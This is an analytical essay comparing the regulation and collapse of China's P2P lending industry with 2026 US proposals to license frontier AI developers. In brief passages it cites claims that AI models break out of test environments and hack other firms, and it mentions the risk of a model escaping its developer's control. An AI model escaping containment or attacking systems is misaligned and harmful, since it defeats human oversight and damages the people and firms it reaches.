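# What China's P2P lending collapse teaches about licensing AI developers

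## The rise and closure of P2P lending in China

In peer-to-peer (P2P) lending, a website or app, called the platform, matches people who have money to lend with people or small firms that want to borrow, without a bank in between. Each lender's money goes to a particular borrower, and the lender bears the loss if that borrower does not repay. China's first platforms opened in 2006 and 2007, and from about 2013 its P2P industry was the largest in the world. Lending peaked in 2017, and by mid-November 2020 no platform was still operating. The Chinese authorities first encouraged the business, then ordered platforms to register, and finally closed the industry.

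The episode is relevant to licensing frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments that license them have to decide when to step in, how to define what they regulate, who keeps the register, who enforces the rules and how to close a firm down. Chinese regulators went wrong on several of these points. Which of their failures could happen again with AI?

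Resemblance between P2P lending and AI development is a poor guide to which lessons carry over. For example, the P2P industry shrank after regulation arrived, but this could be because the rules killed a viable business or because they came too late to save an unsound one. A lesson carries over only if we know how the Chinese failure came about and the conditions that produced it also hold for AI developers. If platforms collapsed because frightened lenders all asked for their money at once, the lesson would not apply to AI developers, whose customers have no savings to withdraw. If instead a register failed because officials had to examine thousands of firms without agreed criteria, the lesson's relevance would depend on whether AI regulators would also lack criteria.

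No published work appears to compare P2P lending and AI development at length, and the scholars and officials who wrote about P2P lending were not writing about AI. Each application to AI is therefore an inference from their evidence, and it could be wrong even if the account of China is right.

### How a P2P loan works

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to borrow RMB 100,000 (about $15,000 at the 2017 exchange rate) for a year and agrees to pay 12 per cent interest. The platform checks the shopkeeper's credit and posts the request, and a hundred lenders put in RMB 1,000 each. The platform charges a fee of, say, RMB 3,000. A year later the shopkeeper repays RMB 112,000 and each lender receives RMB 1,120. The same RMB 1,000 in a one-year bank deposit would have grown to RMB 1,017.50, at the 1.75 per cent rate given in the South China Morning Post's *China's P2P 'financial refugees' face never ending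 wait* (2020).

Now suppose the shopkeeper disappears without repaying anything. The lenders lose RMB 100,000 between them, and the platform keeps its fee. A cautious lender can spread the risk by putting RMB 100 into each of ten loans, but if nine borrowers repay in full and the tenth repays nothing, the lender ends the year with RMB 1,008, less than the bank would have paid. The lender's return therefore depends heavily on how well the platform picks borrowers. Yet in the standard model described in *Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending* (Chen, Kavuri and Milne, 2021), the platform has no claim on the interest or the principal. It earns fees for assessing credit, matching lenders with borrowers and collecting payments.

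Chinese law called platforms in this role *information intermediaries*. Most Chinese platforms went beyond the role by offering a principal guarantee, a promise to repay lenders even if the borrower defaulted. With this guarantee, the platform in the shopkeeper's case would earn a fee of RMB 3,000 but lose RMB 100,000 if the shopkeeper defaulted.

### Why small firms and savers wanted it

China's large banks belong to the state and prefer to lend to state-owned enterprises and big private companies. Chen, Kavuri and Milne cite survey figures showing that only 25 per cent of Chinese firms, and 14 per cent of those with fewer than 20 employees, had a bank loan or line of credit. Small loans cost nearly as much to process as large ones, and small firms often have no audited accounts or collateral. In *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021), a chief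 executive in Beijing said that banks could hardly justify the expense of serving such customers.

Firms that banks turned away borrowed from relatives, business contacts and moneylenders. In 2015 these private loans cost around 20 per cent a year, while P2P rates were about 10 per cent, so a platform could undercut moneylenders and still pay savers far more than banks did.

Savers came to the platforms for higher returns. The central bank held down the interest rates that banks could pay on deposits, and in some years inflation exceeded them. More than 60 per cent of platforms advertised yields between 12 and 24 per cent. The average return fell from 21.3 per cent in 2013 to 10.5 per cent by 2016, but that was still several times the deposit rate. The number of lenders rose from 250,000 to 13.75 million over the same three years, according to the industry tracker Wangdai Zhijia, whose data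 Chen, Kavuri and Milne reproduce.

Officials had hoped above all that the platforms would lend to small businesses, but such lending fell short of the rhetoric. Of the $327.8 billion that Chinese platforms lent in 2017, $97.4 billion, or about 30 per cent, went to small and medium-sized firms. Most of the money went to individuals, though some of them surely spent it on their own businesses.

### From the first platforms to none

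Accounts differ on which firm came first, depending on what counts as a platform. CreditEase (Yixin in Chinese) started in 2006. Its founder, Tang Ning, and other executives personally made the loans, then divided up the resulting claims and sold them to savers through a sales force, according to An Zhuo's (2026) retrospective for the business outlet Yicai, *回看宜信20年，如何从P2P探索者，走向立案侦查、资不抵债*. CreditEase didn't open an online platform until 2012, so Paipaidai, which began in 2007, has the better claim to be China's first online P2P lender.

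Lending on China's P2P platforms rose elevenfold from about RMB 253 billion in 2014 to RMB 2,805 billion in 2017, according to figures collected by Chen, Deakin and colleagues. It then fell to slightly below RMB 1,800 billion in 2018 and RMB 965 billion in 2019. Platforms in the United States lent $17.3 billion in 2017, and those in Britain lent $6 billion. These figures all count new loans. The amount outstanding at any one time was smaller because the average loan in 2016 lasted less than eight months. Outstanding loans peaked at RMB 1.3 trillion in late 2017, according to Caixin Global's *Is China's Once-Booming P2P Sector Facing a Dead End* (2019). That peak was equal to less than 1 per cent of the assets of China's banks.

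| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | CreditEase and Paipaidai begin business |
| To mid-2015 | Officials encourage the industry; no rules specific to P2P lending exist |
| August 2016 | The Interim Measures define platforms as information intermediaries and require them to file with local financial offices |
| June 2018 | Deadline for local offices to finish registering existing platforms |
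| November 2019 | Closure policy: platforms have two years to leave the business or become licensed small-loan companies |
| Mid-November 2020 | No platform is operating |

The 2016 rules came after the collapse of Ezubao, a platform that its owners ran as a Ponzi scheme. BOFIT's *China seeks to rein in online P2P lending market through increased regulation* (2016) summarises the rules, which barred platforms from taking deposits or guaranteeing loans and capped individual borrowing at RMB 200,000 on a single platform and RMB 1 million across all platforms, with caps five times higher for companies. The June 2018 deadline passed without a working register, and in April 2019 the press was still reporting a leaked plan for a pilot registration scheme.

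The last date in the table comes from Liu Fushou, chief lawyer of the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission (CBIRC), the national banking regulator. He announced it at a conference on 27 November 2020, and the government's website carried the statement in Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020). The counts published by China Banking News (2020) are consistent with that date: 29 platforms at the end of June, 15 at the end of August, 6 in mid-October and 3 at the start of November. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, also recorded in its financial stability report the following year that every operating platform had ceased business.

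### Why the counts of platforms differ

Counts of China's P2P platforms vary, and Chen, Kavuri and Milne warn that no definitive statistics exist. Liu put the industry's peak at about 5,000 platforms. Other reports put it near 6,000, and Asia Times gave 5,970 for 2017. The CBIRC's figure for November 2015 was just over 3,600, according to Tang's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021), while Wangdai Zhijia counted 2,595 for that year.

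Much of the gap between the peak figures probably arises because some count only platforms in operation and others count every platform that had ever opened. Wangdai Zhijia counted 2,448 in operation in 2016 and had by then recorded another 3,407 that had gone bust or run into trouble. The total, 5,855, is close to the highest "peak" figures, so those are probably running totals, and it is unlikely that 5,000 or 6,000 platforms ever traded at the same time. The sum is rough, because a platform in trouble might still have been open and so been counted twice. Some of the confusion also comes from error. Chen, Deakin and colleagues date a peak of over 3,000 platforms to 2011, but Wangdai Zhijia counted 50 for that year.

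Another count covers "problematic" platforms, meaning any that had stopped operating, failed to pay out, cheated, gone silent, prompted police involvement or shut down. It therefore includes unprofitable sites whose owners gave them up as well as fraudulent ones. Huang (2022), in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China*, sorts 6,292 recorded exits by cause. The owner closed the business in about 40 per cent of cases, the platform ran short of cash in 19 per cent, the owner absconded in another 19 per cent, and 6 per cent ended in a fraud investigation. On this evidence, fraud explains about a quarter of the exits, though the true share must be higher if some owners who "closed" were concealing fraud. Chen, Kavuri and Milne cite an industry yearbook that attributes more than half of the failures in 2015 to fraud.

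The number of firms in operation, about 2,500 in 2016, is the relevant one for studying registration, because local officials had to examine those firms' files.

### The money still owed

In August 2020, CBIRC chairman Guo Shuqing told state television that platforms still owed investors more than RMB 800 billion (about $115 billion), Chen, Leng and Woo reported for Reuters. This figure measured unpaid claims, some of which borrowers might still repay, although headlines described it as losses. Guo promised to work with the police to pursue the money as long as there was any hope of recovering it.

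The official figure is far higher than those recorded by private trackers. One of them, Wangdai Zhijia, had a total of RMB 177 billion and 2.2 million investors in 2019, but it counted only platforms already known to have failed. Unpaid loans from the platforms that closed later may explain much of the difference.

By February 2021 the police had seized or recovered assets worth more than RMB 80 billion, according to Tang, about a tenth of what lenders were owed. The latest national figure, from China Banking News (2022), is an unpaid balance of RMB 497.4 billion at the end of 2021, down RMB 323.3 billion in the year. That implies a balance of about RMB 821 billion at the start of 2021, which is close to Guo's figure. The fall doesn't show how much cash lenders received, because the balance also shrinks when a lender settles for part of the debt. At the end of 2021, more than a year after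 the number of operating platforms reached zero, 1,169 firms still had old P2P loans on their books.

Individual lenders waited a long time for repayment. He Huifeng, in the South China Morning Post, describes a woman in Shenzhen who had put RMB 200,000 into the platform Tuandai. Five years after the government seized the platform, a court told her that she would get some of her money back.

The Beijing Municipal Government reported in 2022 that both operating platforms and leftover P2P risk in the city had reached zero. These figures could reach zero without counting CreditEase's fixed-return products, which were not P2P loans. CreditEase's P2P arm stopped taking new business in 2019, but the company kept its wealthy clients and sold them these products. A former adviser told An that they were backed in part by small loans of the kind CreditEase had made in its P2P days. On 22 May 2026 the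 company stopped paying out on about RMB 30 billion of the products, and six weeks later investors had no repayment plan, as reported in Caixin's *宜信300亿类固收产品停兑后续* (2026). In October the Beijing police announced criminal measures against Tang Ning and others on suspicion of illegal fundraising.

### Registration, record-filing and licence

English-language accounts of the Chinese rules use "registration", "filing" and "licence" almost interchangeably, although the three differ in what an official may refuse.

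*Registration* means adding a firm to an official list after it files information. The Shanghai firm submits its name, address, owners and a description of its business, and a clerk adds it to the list. In principle, registration grants no permission. The clerk can return an incomplete form but cannot reject the firm for having a bad business model, so a saver who finds the firm on the list learns only that it exists.

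*Record-filing* (bei'an) is the Chinese form of registration, and on paper it worked the same way. The China Banking Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Business Activities of Peer-to-peer Lending* (2016) required a new platform to file with the local financial office, the provincial or city body that was to oversee it, within ten working days of obtaining its ordinary business licence. If the papers were complete, the office had to accept them. Acceptance was not an assessment of the firm's competence, honesty or credit.

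The same article, however, required platforms to apply for a telecommunications permit after filing, and barred them from P2P business without one. A firm therefore could not operate lawfully until its filing was processed. Local offices also used the filing to inspect firms. A checklist on the Shanghai Municipal Government's website lists practices to be corrected before record-filing, such as raising money before finding a project to lend it to, or splitting a long loan into several short ones. A Shanghai firm could therefore submit complete papers and still have to wait while officials decided whether its business practices were acceptable. The filing then worked as a permission, although the Interim Measures set no conditions for granting one.

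A *licence* is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. It is granted on stated conditions and can be withdrawn. In London, the firm would have needed one from April 2014, when Britain began requiring P2P platforms to obtain authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority. Applicants had to show adequate resources and a suitable business model, and the regulator continued to supervise them after approval.

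Chinese P2P platforms faced a true licensing requirement only when leaving the industry. Under the 2019 closure policy, a sound platform could become a small-loan company, which lends its own money, if it had capital of at least RMB 50 million to operate in one region or RMB 1 billion to operate nationwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's once-booming lending industry must close within two years, government notice says*. In mid-2014, the average platform had registered capital of RMB 23.7 million, less than half the regional minimum.

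## Who must ask permission to release frontier AI in 2026

No statute in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get official permission before releasing a new frontier model. Developers must publish safety documents, notify authorities and report accidents, and New York will keep a register of the largest developers. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back the general release of a model at the US government's request and waited for officials to agree to a wider launch. By December, members of Congress had drafted three bills that would give officials legal power over releases, including one that would create a licence.

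### What the states and the European Union require

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the duties in these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them.

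California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish its framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it releases the model. It must also tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days. SB 53 gives officials no power to hold a model back, even if they read the report and think the model is dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to register with the state, publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A first violation can cost $1 million. Illinois's law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

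The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission publishes a list of these models. It does not approve them before release, but it can later order a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

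*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus forming around safety frameworks that developers write, follow and publish. Under that approach, the developer decides when its model is ready and the government learns of the decision.

### How the US government came to decide on a release

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The White House had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to the Mythos announcement. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

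The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer finishing a model that might be good at breaking into computers can ask the government to assess it. Officials score the model on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. On paper, the developer can decline at every step. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

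The 30 days are the government's head start over the trusted partners, not a limit on how long the public would have to wait. As Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, the order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners' early access lasts or set a date by which anyone else gets the model. A developer could comply fully with the procedure and still have no date for a public launch.

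On 12 June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Export controls generally require a company to get a licence before supplying a listed product to foreigners. A public chatbot has foreign users, which is probably why the controls also ended access for Americans. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Fable line had returned by November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis was scoring a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

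On 26 June, two weeks after the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, that officials had asked for a limited preview, and that it had told them which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and wrote that OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch".

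Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI even while many of its details stayed confidential. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and who may read it.

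### Whether this is already a licence

Conner argues in his article for the Center for American Progress that the framework is voluntary in name only. Officials set the standard a model must meet, influence who sees it early and decide when the public gets it, which are the powers of a licensing body. No single step created the system, but he argues that after the government had forced one company's models off the market, every other developer had reason to treat a request as an order.

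The administration says developers take part by choice. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a measure to promote innovation and strengthen cyber defence. The administration's position has some legal support. Just Security observes that the order invokes no statute, and that courts would quickly stop a permit system that Congress had not authorised. A developer that stayed out of the framework would therefore break no law.

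That developer would still have to comply with export controls, which do rest on statutes and carry civil and criminal penalties. The framework needs no penalties of its own if companies believe that officials may use other powers against a model they dislike. An optional procedure can then become, in effect, a requirement to get permission, much as record-filing did in Shanghai.

The release of GPT-5.6 is a clear case of de facto licensing, if that means firms wait for official approval that no law requires. With only two events, two weeks apart, it is harder to show that a system exists. The controls of 12 June cannot have punished Anthropic for refusing to join the framework, because officials had not yet designed it. Conner himself acknowledges that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate,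 since it was already planning to lobby for mandatory evaluations. A better test would come if a developer refused such a request and launched anyway.

By December the government had asked developers for more, but mostly about how they supervise themselves. At the end of September six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December the task force's chairs and the company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety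 Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which still called the accord nonbinding.

The accord covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House has been considering making the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

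An auditor or a board committee may make a company more careful, but neither decides for the government whether a model is released. The summer's informal clearance is separate and seems to have survived. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

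### The three bills

The bill they meant is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 3 December. The other two are the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three House members, and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

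| Bill | Sponsors | Who evaluates the models | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government staff inside the companies | Failure to meet federal safety standards, or a block by the Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | A government block; no binding federal safety standards |

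The FRONTIER Act would require government licences for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that check developers' safety measures, but not for the developers themselves.

In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. His bill is the only one of the three that would create a full licence, because it would make releasing a model without approval unlawful. A developer under the MONITOR Act would need approval for every new model the act covers, whereas a Chinese lending platform filed only once, as a firm. A slow or unclear procedure would therefore hurt the developer repeatedly.

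The SAFE AI Act would also cover companies' internal use of models. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues' summary, the draft that followed would have government evaluators test a model before the company deploys it "internally or externally". Companies often use a new model for their own research before they sell access to it, and a rule that covered only public release would miss that use.

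The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models for the Commerce Department, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim believes this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No Chinese rule on P2P lending closely resembles this, because the government would regulate how a company develops its next product as well as whether it may sell the current one.

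The SAFE AI Act would let developers release a model that meets its standards unless the Commerce Secretary objected, so it would impose legal duties backed by a veto rather than a licence requirement. In practice, this could differ little from licensing. If evaluators must finish their tests before deployment, a developer would have to wait for them much as it would wait for a decision on a licence application.

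The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since it first appeared. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that it took over the part on frontier models from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, aimed for federal oversight of development and deployment. It covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that heavier tiers applied depending on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI over 36 months. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

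If officials have not decided whether a model can be released, the MONITOR Act would keep it off the market, while the FRONTIER Act would allow its release. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, which is likely to be common with new models because even their developers are still discovering what they can do.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is new. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would have displaced so much state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a similar override. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum standard that states may add to.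 If it passed, a developer might have to satisfy both federal evaluators and several state regulators for the same model.

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. None of the bills is close to becoming law.

### Arguments for requiring permission

Supporters of federal rules first argue that self-regulation is weak. Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Schiff (2026) cites social media as a precedent in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, arguing that Congress failed by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. He welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wants a law requiring every company to have them.

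This is a good argument for outside inspection, but it does not show that inspectors must approve a model before release, because an audit law like the one in Illinois also puts outsiders inside the company. Supporters of a licence must also argue that finding a problem after release is too late. Maloy comes close to arguing this when she says that developers should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The argument is strongest when the harm cannot be undone. If criminals use a new model to break into a hospital's network, withdrawing the model the next day does not help the patients. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot withdraw the model at all, because anyone may have kept a copy.

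Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block the release of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports these terms, citing Politico, and quotes a company spokesperson calling them "sensible policies".

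Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, replies that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The dispute is over the burden of proof. A licence requires the developer to satisfy the government that a model is safe enough, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to show that disaster is close. If tests suggested that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, but experts disagreed about how much, a licence would probably block its release and Anthropic's draft would probably allow it. Whether it is worse to wrongly block a model or wrongly release one depends on how likely and how large the harm is, and on what people lose by waiting.

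Licensing also means that developers do not have to trust one another to hold back. A company that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. An OpenAI executive told Politico, in remarks quoted by Just Security, that the company did not think "any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally". OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. In 2026 it proposed mandatory evaluations, which would not necessarily lead to a licence.

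After the events of June, people who distrust the government also have an argument for a statute. If officials are going to decide on releases anyway, the law can make them publish their criteria and answer to a court. Conner would have Congress give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. He does not ask for approval before every release. OpenAI had none of these protections when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. It also had no published standard to meet and no deadline for the government's reply.

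### Arguments against it

The administration's own objection is the harm to innovation. The order's opening section credits American success in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". There is little evidence on how large that harm would be. With GPT-5.6, 12 days passed between the limited release and the report that officials had cleared a broad one. The delay was short, but this is a single case, in which the White House was dealing with one prominent company and had no statutory procedure to follow.

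A formal regime could be slower if the regulator were understaffed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the gate in OpenAI's federal proposals would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep pace with new models. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might assess models faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors could.

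NetChoice, a trade association for technology firms, objected that the audits in an earlier federal draft would endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Confidentiality rules can address much of this concern, and the June order already provides for them when developers give the government access. The objection is also weaker now that six of the largest companies have agreed to allow outside audits.

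A more serious worry is that licensing would protect the leading companies. Just Security argues that these companies benefit from a system that relies on official discretion because they have the access to shape it, and that making the system mandatory would entrench them further. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners and advised companies to approach agencies early, which is easier for a firm with a large Washington office than for a start-up.

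Defenders of the bills and the state laws can reply that the thresholds exempt small companies. No start-up with $10 million in revenue has to register in New York, and few could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But a young company that has just reached the frontier would face the same procedure as Google with far fewer lawyers. Published criteria would help it more than thresholds do, because it could prepare an application without knowing anyone in government.

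The most serious objection is that a government could grant or withhold permission for political ends. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but the safeguards against such abuse look thin. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, had been told to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

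This objection applies at least as strongly to the current arrangement, in which officials can influence a release without publishing a reason. A statute with judicial review would be an improvement, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because a developer that needs approval for its next model has a strong reason not to sue the office that will decide on it.

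## When regulation began and how fast the industry grew

P2P lending in China had no binding rules of its own for nine years, from Paipaidai's launch in 2007 to the Interim Measures of August 2016. The delay mattered most after 2013, when lending was multiplying every year. American lawmakers now have to decide how soon frontier AI developers must comply with any new federal duties, and China's experience is useful evidence about the harm that delay can do.

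### Why the regulators waited

In 2011 all the P2P platforms together lent only about $500 million. Chen, Kavuri and Milne say the government had not acted by then because the industry was tiny. They read its inaction after 2012 as deliberate, and connect it to a crisis that began in the city of Wenzhou in April 2011. The crisis hit the informal lending that most small firms relied on. Small and medium-sized firms provided about 70 per cent of China's employment, and the government had tried repeatedly, with little success, to get them more credit. P2P platforms offered to supply it without government money.

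The Communist Party's leadership adopted financial inclusion, meaning better access to finance for people and firms that banks neglect, as an aim in 2013. In July 2015 Premier Li Keqiang's government announced "Internet Plus", a plan to increase growth through internet businesses. Chen, Deakin and colleagues argue that both policies led to the hands-off approach to P2P lending. Internet Plus came too late to explain the early years, but it helps explain why regulators were still encouraging the platforms in the summer of 2015.

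According to Xu, Taylor and Ren's *Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole*, internet finance companies faced almost no entry requirements, and the central bank praised the sector while rarely mentioning its risks. As an example of this tolerance, the paper describes Makev, a start-up that sold shares to more than a thousand people through the shopping site Taobao in 2013. The securities regulator stopped the sale as an illegal public offering, but it told the founder only to protect the existing shareholders, report regularly and not do it again.

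P2P lending was tiny compared with the banks, and according to Chen, Kavuri and Milne, the authorities also believed they could simply close the industry if it went wrong. China had tried other reforms in this spirit. Deng Xiaoping had said the state could close the country's new stock exchanges and reopen them later. But closing a lending platform doesn't settle its loans, and it removes the firm that kept the records and collected the payments.

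The banking regulator, the CBRC, also did not understand the business well. An official at a loan registration bureau in Wenzhou told Chen, Deakin and colleagues in December 2018 that even in 2015 the CBRC knew little about what P2P firms were doing and could not easily regulate them. This is the recollection of one person outside the CBRC, but it is plausible because platforms usually set themselves up as consultancies and had no duty to register with a financial regulator.

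Regulators could at least see that platforms were failing. Xu and colleagues report 92 problem platforms in 2013 and 275 in 2014. The operators of one, Hengjin Lending, ran away within a day of its launch. Even a regulator who didn't understand the industry's contracts could see from these cases that strangers could open a website, collect savings and disappear.

### The guidelines of July 2015

In July 2015, ten government agencies issued guidelines that the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2015) described as the first comprehensive regulation of internet finance. The agencies made the CBRC responsible for P2P lending, told platforms to keep client money in separate accounts at a qualified bank, and required them to disclose their finances and operations to clients.

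Much of the document, however, was about promoting the industry. The agencies promised tax relief for young companies, support for stock market listings and simpler administrative procedures. They called internet finance a new thing that needed "moderately relaxed regulatory policies" (Xu and colleagues' translation). Xu and colleagues found that most of the provisions were statements of principle, with few specific rules. For example, the guidelines required platforms to file their websites with the telecommunications authorities, but Norton Rose Fulbright could not tell whether this was a formality or a new permit.

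The Supreme People's Court issued more precise rules the following month, but it too loosened the existing ones. Courts would enforce interest of up to 24 per cent a year on private loans and treat anything above 36 per cent as illegal. Norton Rose Fulbright considered the previous limit, four times the rate on a comparable bank loan, less favourable to online lenders.

### The Ezubao fraud

Ezubao, part of Yucheng Group, was one of the best-known platforms in China. It offered savers high interest on loans to business projects and guaranteed the investments itself. Its slick marketing and deceptive endorsements gave the impression that the government backed it. About 95 per cent of the projects were fake. Ezubao was a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with money from newer ones, so it could honour its guarantee only while new money kept coming in.

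Rapid growth makes such a fraud hard to see. Suppose a platform takes RMB 100 million for an invented project, promises 12 per cent, and its owners spend the money. A year later it owes investors RMB 112 million and has earned nothing. If its takings quadruple in the second year, as lending across the industry did in both 2014 and 2015, it collects RMB 400 million, pays every investor on time and has RMB 288 million left. If it collects only RMB 100 million again, it cannot pay them in full. An investor who judged platforms by whether they paid on time could not have told the fraud from an honest business until growth slowed.

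Ezubao failed in December 2015. Tens of thousands of investors protested in the streets, and some travelled to Beijing to demonstrate outside central government offices. Ezubao's chairman admitted at his trial that the company had fabricated projects to raise money.

Sources agree that Ezubao had roughly 900,000 investors but differ on how much they lost. Chen, Kavuri and Milne give a trading volume of RMB 74.6 billion by 8 December 2015. Xu and colleagues write that the company took in more than RMB 50 billion, while Chen, Deakin and colleagues describe more than RMB 50 billion as losses. Trading volume can count the same money twice if an investor is repaid and reinvests. Losses are smaller than the money taken in, because a Ponzi scheme repays some investors before it collapses. The RMB 50 billion, or about RMB 55,000 per investor, is therefore probably what Ezubao collected rather than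 what investors lost.

The Ezubao fraud probably hastened the 2016 rules more than it caused them, though it is often treated as the reason for them. Xu and colleagues list a version of the Interim Measures dated December 2015, the month Ezubao failed, so officials had probably begun drafting before then.

### Whether earlier rules would have been better

The best argument for waiting is that a regulator who writes rules too early may write them for the wrong business. Paipaidai began by matching lenders with borrowers. Rules written for it in 2010 would probably have covered credit checks and disclosure. They might have left out platforms that guaranteed loans, or that made loans themselves and sold them on, because those models spread later.

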